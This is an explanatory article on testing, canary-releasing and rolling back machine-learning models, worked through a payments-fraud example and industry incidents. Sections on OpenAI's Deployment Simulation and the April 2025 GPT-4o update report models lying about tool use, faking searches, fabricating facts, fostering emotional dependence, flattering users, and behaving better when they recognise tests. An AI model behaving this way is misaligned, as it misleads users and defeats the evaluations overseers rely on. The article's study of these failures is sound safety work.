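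Replay and shadow tests can't show how people would have reacted to the new version's decisions, because only the old version's decisions took effect. For example, if the old version refused the first payment on a stolen card, the thief probably gave up, but he might have made five more payments if the new version had approved the first. The records contain only one attempted payment, so a replay counts one miss instead of six.

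Replay tests are harder with text because a correct answer may not match the expected one. In Murphy and Underwood's example, the test question is how many legs humans have, and the expected answer is "two". A more careful model might reply that most people have two but some have one or none. An automatic comparison would flag this answer even though it is correct.

Uber requires validation before release, including replay against historical data, and offers two kinds of shadow test. Teams with complicated business rules can choose which traffic to copy and write their own checks. Other teams get an automatic test, which for now mainly looks for changes in the predictions. Uber automated shadowing after noticing that teams followed similar stages, according to its paper *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models*. A check on the overall mix of predictions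 wouldn't catch a version that is worse for one group of merchants.

Uber also scores each family of models on recent offline evaluation, shadow testing, unit tests and performance monitoring. By mid-2025, over 75% of its critical models had reached at least the "Intermediate" level. The score records whether teams have these safeguards, so a model could score well even if its tests measure the wrong thing.

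Cloud providers offer the later stages as built-in features. AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* describes a canary option that moves traffic in two steps and a linear option that moves it in several equal steps. A "baking period" follows each shift, during which alarms can trigger an automatic return to the old version. An hour-long baking period is enough to notice crashes, but it is too short to catch problems that appear only in the payments company's disputes, which take 45 days.

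### How many payments a canary needs

If a failure affects a proportion p of payments, the probability that n payments include no example of it is (1 – p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln 20 ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

The company needs 600,000 payments to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs once in 200,000 payments. A canary release that receives 1% of payments handles 10,000 a day, so it takes 60 days. A shadow test on all payments takes about 14 hours, but it reveals the failure only if the failure is visible in the model's scores.

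The same rule limits what the company can conclude from a canary release without failures. If 10,000 payments pass without a failure, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. At full scale, that could still mean 300 failures a day.

Many failures aren't new events but increases in something that already happens. If 0.10% of payments normally lead to a complaint, the company might want to detect a rise to 0.12%, or 200 more complaints a day. The number of payments needed for each version is

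n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 – p₁) + p₂(1 – p₂)) ÷ (p₂ – p₁)²

where p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power). The answer is about 431,000 payments for each version.

| What the company wants to detect | Payments through the new version | Days at 1% | Days at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case of a failure that affects 1 payment in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 | 0.3 |
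| One case of a failure that affects 1 payment in 200,000 | 600,000 | 60 | 6 |
| A rise from 0.10% to 0.20% | 23,500 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| A rise from 0.10% to 0.12% | 431,000 | 43 | 4.3 |
| A rise from 0.10% to 0.11% | 1,650,000 | 165 | 16.5 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many payments. Changes in common events are much easier to measure. In describing its automated releases of app features, Uber reports needing only about 18,000 users across both groups to be 90% confident that a measure averaging about 0.8 hasn't changed by more than 3%.

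The company can save time by comparing the canary with all the other payments instead of a control group of equal size. It then knows the old rate almost exactly, so the canary needs only 237,000 payments, which takes 24 days.

These figures leave out label delay. If the evidence comes from disputes, the 43 days become 88, and by then the company has trained two more versions. A better plan is to run a 10% canary for 4.3 days, put the old version back, and wait for the disputes. This exposes the same 431,000 payments but produces a result in about 50 days. If the new version misses 40% of fraud instead of 30%, the trial lets through about 43 extra frauds, which cost $4,300. Leaving the 10% canary running while the disputes came in would cost about $49,000.

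### Deciding when to stop

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix, wanting to catch problems early, repeatedly ran statistical tests designed to be run only once. This caused false alarms, so Netflix adopted an anytime-valid test, which allows repeated checks without inflating the false alarm rate. Netflix also added a second stopping rule for good releases, because a canary with nothing wrong could otherwise run forever. This rule ends the canary once the data show that any remaining difference is too small to matter.

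They also compare whole distributions instead of averages. Netflix measures how long a film takes to start after someone presses play. A new version can have the same average as the old one but more very long waits, and people who already have slow connections suffer most. At the payments company, both versions could average 50 milliseconds even if the new one was slightly faster for most payments but took ten seconds for one in 1,000, delaying a thousand customers a day at the till.

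Companies with a fixed deadline can use a group sequential design, which spreads the permitted error over a limited number of looks at the data. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) describes one developed at Meta, where tests of new features normally ran for 14 days. Each day from day five, a program calculates the probability that the final result will pass the usual threshold for launch. The team launches the feature if this probability is above an upper limit and abandons it if the probability is below a lower one. Otherwise the test continues, for up to 17 days. The researchers used simulations to set these limits so that tests are as short as possible while false positives are kept to 10% and power is at least 80%.

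Across about 2,000 real experiments, the average duration fell by 43%, to 8 days. The design had to account for the same users returning every day, since a second day of data from the same people adds less information than a day of data from new people.

The guarantee also fails if people ignore the rule, because continuing with a feature that should be abandoned gives it more chances to cross the launch limit by luck. Perini and colleagues therefore want software to carry out the decision, with exceptions only for data problems specified in advance. The payments company should copy the early stop for bad results but be wary of the early launch, because good average results after five days are no evidence about a failure that takes 60 days to show up once.

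Late labels cause a different problem, because the new version can change how long the evidence takes to arrive. Suppose it lets through more small frauds, which customers are slow to dispute. With the earlier figures for small purchases, customers would have disputed 180 of the old version's missed frauds after ten days and only 160 of the new version's, even though the new version misses a third more.

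*Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) deals with this by estimating only what has happened so far. For any date, the method gives one range for the total outcome by that date if everyone had received the new version, and another if everyone had received the old one. The ranges remain valid however often the company checks the results, and they don't assume that later customers behave like earlier ones. But they don't predict which version will be ahead next month. For this reason, Lindon and Kallus advise against declaring a winner early, and in many cases would keep watching until every customer has been observed for a set period, which is 45 days for the payments company.

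### Letting an algorithm choose the size of each step

Most companies choose steps such as 1%, 5% and 25% by habit. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, calculate them from a budget for harm. The company decides how much damage a release may do in total and how small the chance of exceeding that amount must be:

P(total harm stays within the budget) ≥ 1 – δ

Before each stage, the algorithm uses the results so far to estimate how much harm the new version might do per customer. It then picks the largest group for which the risk of using up the remaining budget is below that stage's share of δ. The group never exceeds half of the customers, since an even split gives the most precise comparison.

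A simplified version for the payments company starts with a budget of $5,000. In the worst case, the new version misses all the fraud that the old one caught, which is 700 frauds per million payments at $100 each, or 7 cents a payment. The first stage can therefore include about 71,000 payments. If that stage does no harm and shows that the extra cost is at most 1 cent a payment, the second stage can include 500,000.

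In simulations with a 5% tolerance, the algorithm exceeded its budget only about 1.2% of the time, even when the outcomes didn't follow the bell curve it assumes. It failed when the new version got worse at every stage, because it assumes the next stage will resemble the previous ones. A fraud-detection model could easily worsen this way as thieves find its weak points and share them.

The researchers also compared the algorithm with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, using simulated individuals because the real data were private. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen a schedule close to one the algorithm produced. This suggests the algorithm's steps are reasonable, but not that they prevent more harm than steps chosen by experienced people.

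The budget is useful even without the algorithm, because a company has to decide in advance how much a mistake may cost. The algorithm needs the results of one stage before it can plan the next, so four stages would take six months if disputes are the measure.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

A company that runs a chatbot can't replay old conversations as simply as old payments, because each conversation includes the old model's replies and the user's reactions to them. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation that partly solves this problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method in five steps.

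1. A program takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes details that identify users, and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automatic audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another model grades the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour, and its rates become the forecasts.
5. After release, the same grader measures real conversations, so that OpenAI can check the forecasts.

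The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI preregistered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment and lying about the use of tools. It registered the first forecasts on March 6, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered the final ones on April 20, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the results couldn't have influenced the forecasts. The forecasts for earlier versions were retrospective.

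OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in its forecasts of behavior rates. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied much more.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | Forecast | Rate in previous version | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
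| Lying about tools | 198 | 65 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 25 | 18 | 39 |
| Fabricating facts | 127 | 268 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 1.7 | 11 | 35 |

The first forecast was very accurate and would have given OpenAI warning of a threefold increase. The last forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and assuming no change would have been much closer.

OpenAI emphasizes how well the method predicts whether a problem will become more or less common. Among changes by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). A set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used for launch decisions did so in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of that set's six errors concerned extremist content, where the prompts produced no violations from any version and so predicted no change. Across all 27 comparisons, including small changes,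 the method was correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

The 13 cases also make the method look better than it is, because nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot. Over all 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on the preregistered measure than assuming that every rate would stay the same (p = 0.66). A company deciding whether to release a model can treat the simulation as good evidence of a large change in some behaviours, but not yet as a reliable estimate of every rate.

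To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The prompts were right, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation, which turned out to be the main cause of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, changes in what users asked would have produced an error of at most about a factor of 2.5. OpenAI had generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a mismatch it has since corrected.

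Tools remain difficult to simulate, because web pages and files change and an untested model shouldn't act on live systems. For 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, researchers had a language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only access to networks. A second model then compared a real session with a simulated one and picked which was real. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these resources and 49.5% with them, while random guessing would give 50%.

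Models can often recognize ordinary chatbot tests, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with customers. The simulation was much harder to recognize for GPT-5.2, which classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones (5.4%), compared with at least 98.9% of cases in traditional evaluations.

OpenAI still doesn't expect to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Its search for new kinds of misbehaviour is even less sensitive, because the researchers assume that the audit will detect a problem only after ten examples. They also allow for up to ten new problems at once, with a 5% chance of missing any. With 700,000 conversations, this limits the search to problems that occur at least once in 35,000. Under the 3/p rule, 105,000 conversations would be enough to find a problem that rare, because the rule requires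 only one example.

One of the 20 behaviours was encouraging users to depend emotionally on the chatbot. This was about three times as common in GPT-5.4 as forecast (32 per 100,000 rather than 11). OpenAI had good reason to track it, because a year earlier the company had released to everyone a model with a related fault.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the next update, which made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

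OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and a set of reward signals scores them. The new version added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

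Offline tests of the update's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. Safety tests concentrated on serious harms, such as helping malicious users. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI had researchers working on related questions, but its release process didn't include a test for sycophancy.

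OpenAI released the new version because its metrics were good, despite a few people's unease. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

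Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the A/B test results are good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates first.

The staged rollout failed here partly because it was too short. The new version went from a small test to all users in about a day, and OpenAI needed another two days to recognize the problem. A slower increase would have exposed fewer people over the same weekend. But it would have helped only if OpenAI had been looking at the right evidence, and the A/B test measured only thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so good ratings were to be expected whether the model was helpful or merely flattering.

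### What a canary needs to measure

The payments company could make the same mistake. If it trained a model to reduce disputes and then judged the canary by disputes, a version that refused every doubtful payment would look excellent, so the company would also have to measure wrong refusals. A canary should include at least one measure that can get worse when the training objective improves.

Each measure also has to produce evidence before the next step. This is a reasonable set for the payments company.

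| Measure | What it would reveal | When the evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Failed requests and the slowest 0.1% of responses | Faults in the serving software | Minutes |
| Share of payments refused, by supplier | A version that mishandles one supplier's data | Hours |
| Replies from cardholders asked about their payments | Missed fraud and wrong refusals | Days |
| Disputes | Missed fraud that the other measures overlooked | 45 days |

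The table omits small groups of merchants because a 1% canary receives only 200 payments a day from a group that accounts for 2% of all payments. The company should check these groups in the replay and the shadow test.

Measures designed for ordinary software cover only the first row or two. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the automatic health checks that every change to Meta's code and settings must pass. The default checks look at processor load, memory, crashes and errors. The owners of each service can add their own, but most never changed the defaults. A company that wants canaries to measure the quality of a model's decisions should therefore make that a default check rather than rely on each team to add it.

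Meta also had trouble with false alarms. Some checks ran on groups too small to give a stable result, so they failed at random, and engineers stopped investigating the failures. Owners can now set a check to skip the smallest canaries, and can test a new check on 30 days of past data before using it. Over a year, these and other improvements cut the share of false positives from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the reported figure was only slightly too low.

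Generated text is hard to evaluate without human opinion. Murphy and Underwood describe a talk by Brendan Burns of Microsoft on how Azure, the company's cloud service, checks new models. Other language models judge the answers, and Microsoft looks at whether enough employees gave them the equivalent of a thumbs-up. Murphy and Underwood think this prevents outrageous answers but gives no clear measure of quality. It also shares a weakness with OpenAI's A/B test, since employees may like flattering answers too. Before starting a canary, a company should decide who can stop it because of a doubt that the metrics don't support. OpenAI's testers in effect lacked that authority.

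### Two objections to canary releases

Murphy and Underwood doubt that canary releases work as well for models as for other software. Their first objection is that a model's behaviour depends heavily on what its users do, which changes over time. If a canary needs weeks to produce convincing evidence, it interferes with the release schedule. The payments company's 60-day canary would span two monthly releases, and Uber retrains many of its models daily or weekly.

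*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds that researchers have given little formal attention to canaries for models when the data are shifting. Conditions change during the comparison, and the new version may have learned from the same bad data that prompted the company to retrain. If nobody finds the cause of the cents error, for example, the company may retrain on payments that include the inflated amounts. The new version will have learned that amounts of 4,000 from this supplier are usually harmless, so it will do better than the old one in a canary. Once the supplier goes back to dollars, it may do worse than the old one.

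A control group addresses part of this objection. KL and colleagues prefer to compare changed machines with unchanged ones running at the same time, because weekends and traffic surges then affect both. A fixed limit would cause false alarms on busy days or need constant adjustment. But the comparison covers only the canary period. Two versions that perform equally well in November may differ in December, when people buy presents from shops they have never used before. Replaying last December's payments would help detect such differences, and engineers can use shadow tests to look for rare failures without waiting 60 days.

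The second objection is that companies often run several models at once, and these can influence one another, which leaves no stable baseline for comparison. At the payments company, a thief whose payment is refused will often try again. If the company chooses a version at random for each payment, the second attempt may reach the other version, so each version's results depend partly on what the other did. The company can fix this by assigning each card, rather than each payment, to a version.

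Sharing training data is harder to fix. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, cite a field experiment on a large recommendation system in which one group of users received more recent content. The other group also began to see more recent content, although its algorithm had not changed. Both algorithms were learning from everyone's clicks, so the new one changed the old one's training data.

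They then proved that such sharing can reverse the result of an A/B test. In their mathematical model, an algorithm repeatedly chooses between options and learns only about the ones it tries. A greedy algorithm always picks the option that has done best so far. On its own, it can settle on a poor option and never discover a better one, so its losses keep growing in proportion to time. When it shares data with an algorithm that experiments, it learns about the better options without experimenting itself, and its total losses stay below a fixed limit. The greedy algorithm therefore wins the A/B test, but if the company adopts it for everyone, it no longer gets data from the other algorithm's experiments. Sharing doesn't reverse the result if the worse algorithm is worse because it experiments too much.

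A fraud model similarly learns from approved payments, because only those can lead to disputes. A cautious version that refused every doubtful payment could still learn from the ones the other version approved. So it might do well in a test, then become steadily less accurate once it was making all the decisions.

The company could train each version only on its own data, but a 1% canary would give the new version just ten frauds a day. Engineers would also have to maintain two sets of data. Alternatively, the company could use a switchback design, sending all payments to one version for a week and then to the other. The versions would then handle payments from different weeks, and some effects of the first week's decisions would appear in the second.

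Li, Wang and Wang propose using the gradual increase in traffic to check the test's result. If the company gives more traffic to the version that seems better and overall performance gets worse, the test has probably picked the wrong version. This check needs no extra data or software, but it compares results from different times. If the new version's share of traffic rises from 10% to 50% in the first week of December, the company can't easily tell whether losses rose because of the new version or Christmas.

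## Rolling back, finding the cause and updating the model

When a canary or a monitor reveals a problem, the quickest fix is often to restore an earlier version of the system and look for the cause afterwards. The rollback takes minutes if the company has prepared for it. If it hasn't, the old version may fail too, leaving the team with two faults to deal with at once.

### What a version has to include

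Training produces a model's weights, the internal numbers that stay fixed while the model is in use. The same weights can lead to different decisions if anything around them changes. Murphy and Underwood therefore want a version to identify the training data, any adjustments after the main training, the finished model, its filters and its system prompt. They also want it to identify architecture changes that should make no difference, because occasionally they do. Customers who rent a model over the internet can rarely check any of this. Murphy and Underwood give the example that there is no guarantee the system named GPT-4o at 16:18 is the same as the one with that name at 18:16.

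The payments company would need to save at least the following along with the weights.

| Part | What to save | What can happen if the company restores only the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | The code that turns raw payments into inputs | The old model misreads the new inputs |
| Serving code | The program that runs the model, and its libraries | The old file doesn't load, or its scores change slightly |
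| Settings | The refusal threshold, limits and routing | The company judges old scores by a threshold meant for new ones |
| Training data | A fixed copy of the payments and labels | Nobody can rebuild the model or investigate it |
| System prompt and filters | The exact text given to the language model that sorts messages | The old model gets instructions written for the new one |

Suppose the team changes the data preparation code to convert amounts from dollars to cents, and trains version 12 of the fraud model on the converted amounts. Version 12 misses 40% of fraud instead of 30%, which costs $10,000 a day, so an engineer restores version 11's weights but leaves the new data preparation code in place. Version 11 then reads a $40 grocery bill as $4,000, as it did when one supplier switched to cents, but now the error affects every payment. If it again refuses one honest payment in ten,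 it turns away 100,000 customers a day and costs the company $1,000,000. The range check doesn't catch the error because the team converted its limits to cents too. A limit on refusals would stop the model within minutes, but the company would then have no working model.

Forgetting to restore a setting during a rollback causes damage that is harder to notice. Suppose version 12 gives higher scores than version 11, so the team raised the refusal threshold from 0.09 to 0.50. If they roll back to version 11 but leave the threshold at 0.50, it catches only 400 of the day's 1,000 frauds instead of 700. Refusals fall from 2,500 a day to 500, so no customers complain.

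Restoring the old data preparation code as well fixes the problem with cents, unless the company has also converted its stored records. In that case, the old code reads each card's spending history in cents. Engineers can avoid this by adding a new field for cents and continuing to fill the old one until they are sure they won't need to roll back. They should also give the whole bundle one release number and restore all of it or none. To check that a rollback works, they can run the previous release on a few thousand saved payments every month and compare its decisions with the ones it made at the time.

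The last-known-good version isn't always the previous one. The company replaces its model every 30 days, but disputes take 45 days, so complete results for a version's first day arrive 15 days after the company replaces it. If version 12 fails on its first day, version 11 has no complete results yet, while version 10 has about 15 days of them. But version 10 learned from older payments, so it will be worse at catching recent kinds of fraud. The company would normally go back to version 11 if its early results looked good, and keep version 10 ready in case those results were misleading.

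*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 18 engineers who ran models in production. Several replaced a bad model with a simpler, older or retrained one. A simpler model is a sensible fallback because it has fewer inputs that someone might change without remembering that the model depends on them.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic in 2025

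The complaints about Claude in August 2025 had three causes, all in the software that serves the models, so restoring old weights would not have fixed any of them. Anthropic sells its models through its own service, Amazon's and Google's, and runs them on three kinds of chip.

On August 5, the system began sending some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because the system tended to send follow-up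 messages to the same server that had answered the earlier request. On Google's service, less than 0.0004% of requests were sent to the wrong servers.

On August 25, engineers misconfigured the servers that use Google's TPU chips. The models then occasionally produced text that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer, or obvious errors in code.

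The third fault had a longer history. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, then picking at random from the most likely ones. Claude runs on many chips at once, which have to agree on which tokens are the most likely. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. The underlying problem was that some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit ones, so they could rank different tokens first.

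On August 26, 2025, the engineers deployed a fix for this mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain models and batch sizes. Turning on debugging tools could also change whether the bug appeared, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

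Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations and released them to small canary groups first. Anthropic says the evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where things had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change, which looked routine.

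### Three product changes in 2026

Six months later, users again complained that Claude had become worse, this time mainly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the products built around the models. The models and the API that other companies use to access them were unaffected.

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long Claude thinks before it answers. Some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, the lower setting gave slightly worse answers much faster. Users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, so Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change. Most people still left it at the default, and the company restored the old default on April 7.

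On March 26, engineers changed the program to delete Claude's older reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, which was meant to make resuming slightly cheaper. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less of a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used tools oddly. The bug also prevented the system from reusing stored text, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than they expected.

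This change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The third change, on April 16, added a line to the system prompt telling Claude to write at most 25 words between tool uses and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing individual lines of the prompt, and one test showed that this instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They removed the instruction on April 20.

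The six faults lasted for very different lengths of time.

| Fault | Days from start to first repair | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 | Correct the routing code |
| Wrong setting on TPU servers | 8 | Roll back |
| New code for choosing tokens | 9 for one model, 17 for another | Roll back, then replace the shortcut |
| Less thinking by default | 34 | Restore the old default |
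| Reasoning deleted at every turn | 15 | Patch the bug |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 4 | Remove the line |

Simple repairs did not always end incidents quickly. The fault that lasted longest could have been fixed in minutes by changing a default, but the company first tried to keep the new default and explain it better.

### Working out which change is to blame

Overlapping faults are hard to separate because each affects different people from a different date, and together they look like a vague decline. Undoing one change at a time can also mislead engineers. Suppose two changes at the payments company each cause it to refuse Irish cards, one through a faulty list of countries and the other through a new rule. If an engineer undoes either one alone, the refusals continue, so neither change appears to be a cause.

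A safer method is to return to the last-known-good release, confirm that the problem has gone, and add the changes back one at a time. With ten changes, this takes at most ten tests, compared with 1,024 to test every combination. It still reveals a problem that needs two particular changes together, because the problem appears when the engineer adds the second one. If only one change causes the problem, the engineer can find it in about four tests by testing half of the remaining candidates each time.

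Ablation means removing one part of a system to measure its effect. It is best to remove the part from the full system, as Anthropic did with its system prompt, instead of testing it alone. The word limits caused damage in combination with other changes to the prompt, so testing that line by itself might not have revealed the problem.

Small effects also take large tests to detect. If a model solves 70% of programming tasks and a change reduces this to 67%, the formula for canary releases gives about 3,800 tasks for each version. A test with a few hundred tasks would usually miss the drop. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty then cancel out.

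Anthropic also promised soak periods, similar to AWS's baking periods, for any change that might make Claude less capable. The bug that deleted reasoning could appear only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a five-minute test of a fresh session would have missed it. But a soak period helps little if the people testing the change use different software from the customers. Anthropic's staff often used a version meant for testing new features, and the company now wants more of them to use the exact public version.

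After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. A benchmark on a correctly configured server can't detect requests going to the wrong servers. Even on the live system, a benchmark might have missed the routing fault at first. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, Claude normally answers 70% correctly, and a wrong server turns a quarter of the answers from right to wrong. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the score falls by 0.2 percentage points, well within the usual variation of about 1.4 points. At 16%, it falls by four points, which engineers would probably notice. A program that counted short requests arriving at the long-text servers would have been far more sensitive, since the count should have been zero, but engineers would have had to anticipate that failure.

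### Rollback, switching off, patching and retraining

The payments company has four main ways to repair a fault.

| Repair | Time needed | Main risk | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Minutes, if rehearsed | The old version doesn't fit current data, or lacks recent improvements | A bad release |
| Switching a feature off | Minutes | The rest of the system has never run without it | One faulty input or optional step |
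| Patch | Hours or days | It hides a deeper fault, or stays in place too long | A fault with a known cause |
| Retraining | Days, plus weeks of staged rollout | The new model learns from bad data or loses old abilities | A lasting change in fraud or customers |

For large language models, finding the cause and updating the model are slower than rolling back. Murphy and Underwood estimate that training a new model can take months and cost millions of dollars, while changing a system prompt or redoing some of the later training can take days or weeks with proper tests. They also think rebuilding the program that serves the model is usually pointless, because that program does little more than load the model and pass requests back and forth. Anthropic's faults of 2025 are a strong counterexample, since all three were in the serving systems.

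Companies can combine repairs, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt before rolling the model back. Cloudflare's engineers only had to restore an earlier feature file.

The quickest patch for the supplier's switch to cents is to divide its amounts by 100. But if the supplier later goes back to dollars, the patch will turn a $4,000 purchase into a $40 one, which the model may approve. The patch therefore needs an expiry date and its own range check. Alternatively, the team could replace the amount in this supplier's payments with a typical value. It should first test this on old payments with known labels to see how much fraud the model misses without the real amount.

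A team can roll back a release before it is certain of the cause. Suppose complaints begin just after a release. Keeping the new version loses the company $10,000 a day if the release is to blame, while rolling back loses improvements worth $1,000 a day if it isn't. Rolling back is then the better choice if there is more than about a 9% chance that the release is to blame. Anthropic followed similar logic when it rolled back the new token code for Sonnet 4, although its engineers had not been able to reproduce the bug on that model. Before a rollback, the team should save the logs, inputs, scores and a copy of the exact release, or it may never find the cause.

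### What retraining can bring back

Retraining uses recent data, which the old model's decisions have shaped. The payments company now leaves unchecked refusals out of the training data, but this creates a new problem.

Suppose thieves attempt 200 gift-card frauds a day and version 11 refuses nearly all of them. The training data for version 12 then includes all the honest gift-card purchases that version 11 approved but few of the frauds. Version 12 may therefore treat gift-card purchases as low-risk and approve the 200 frauds a day. If nobody notices until the disputes are complete, 45 days later, the company will have approved 9,000 frauds at a cost of $900,000. The next version, trained on those disputes, can refuse such payments again, but that removes them from the data once more, and the cycle could repeat for years.

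The random messages to cardholders offer a way out, because they cover one payment in ten, including refused ones. If everyone answers, the company learns the truth about 250 of its 2,500 daily refusals, of which about 70 are frauds. It can then count each of these payments ten times in training:

weight = 1 ÷ probability of being chosen

Over a month, 2,100 known frauds stand in for the 21,000 that the model stopped. The weights don't correct for cardholders who never reply.

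Regression tests check whether a known error has returned. Shankar and colleagues found that engineers add failures discovered in service to the data they use to evaluate later models, and also patch known failures with hand-written rules. The payments company could set aside 500 confirmed gift-card frauds, of which version 11 catches 480, and refuse to release any version that catches fewer than 450. If version 12 caught only 60, the team would find the problem before release.

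The test should require a minimum rate of right answers rather than a right answer in every case, since any retraining changes a few decisions. The team must also keep these payments out of the training data, or a model could pass by memorizing them. It should store the payments in their raw form and run them through the current data preparation code, so that the test still works when the data format changes.

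False alarms add up over many regression tests, as they do over many inputs. Engineers may then start to ignore failed tests, as engineers at Meta did with the health checks. The tests also can't detect an error that nobody has recorded, so the company still needs to monitor a retrained model and roll it out in stages.

### Updates approved in advance

In some industries, a company may also need a regulator's permission to change a model. For medical devices, this protects patients from untested changes, but it can delay repairs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers seek approval for certain future changes when they first submit a device, by describing the changes in a predetermined change control plan.

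The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each one. The agency first issued the guidance on December 4, 2024, and the current version on August 18, 2025, according to Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

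Suppose a manufacturer has a model that detects lesions in scans and expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan might be to retrain the model on scans from the new machines and release the new version only if it detects at least as many lesions as the old one on scans from every type of machine. The impact assessment would consider whether improving results on new scanners could worsen them on old ones. The plan would not cover extending the model to children.

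The main safety benefit is that the company chooses the test before it sees the results. A plan is less helpful in an emergency, because an unforeseen fault may need a repair that the plan doesn't include. The payments company isn't subject to these rules but could adopt the idea. Monthly retraining would go ahead automatically if the new version passed fixed tests, but a new input or data format would need somebody's approval.

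The European Union has a similar arrangement for AI systems that its AI Act classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. It makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in service, if the provider specified the changes in advance and documented them at the first assessment. A change such as a new operating system or software architecture may require a new assessment, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128*. The recital describes the exception as covering systems that adapt automatically, so a model that engineers retrain every month may not qualify.

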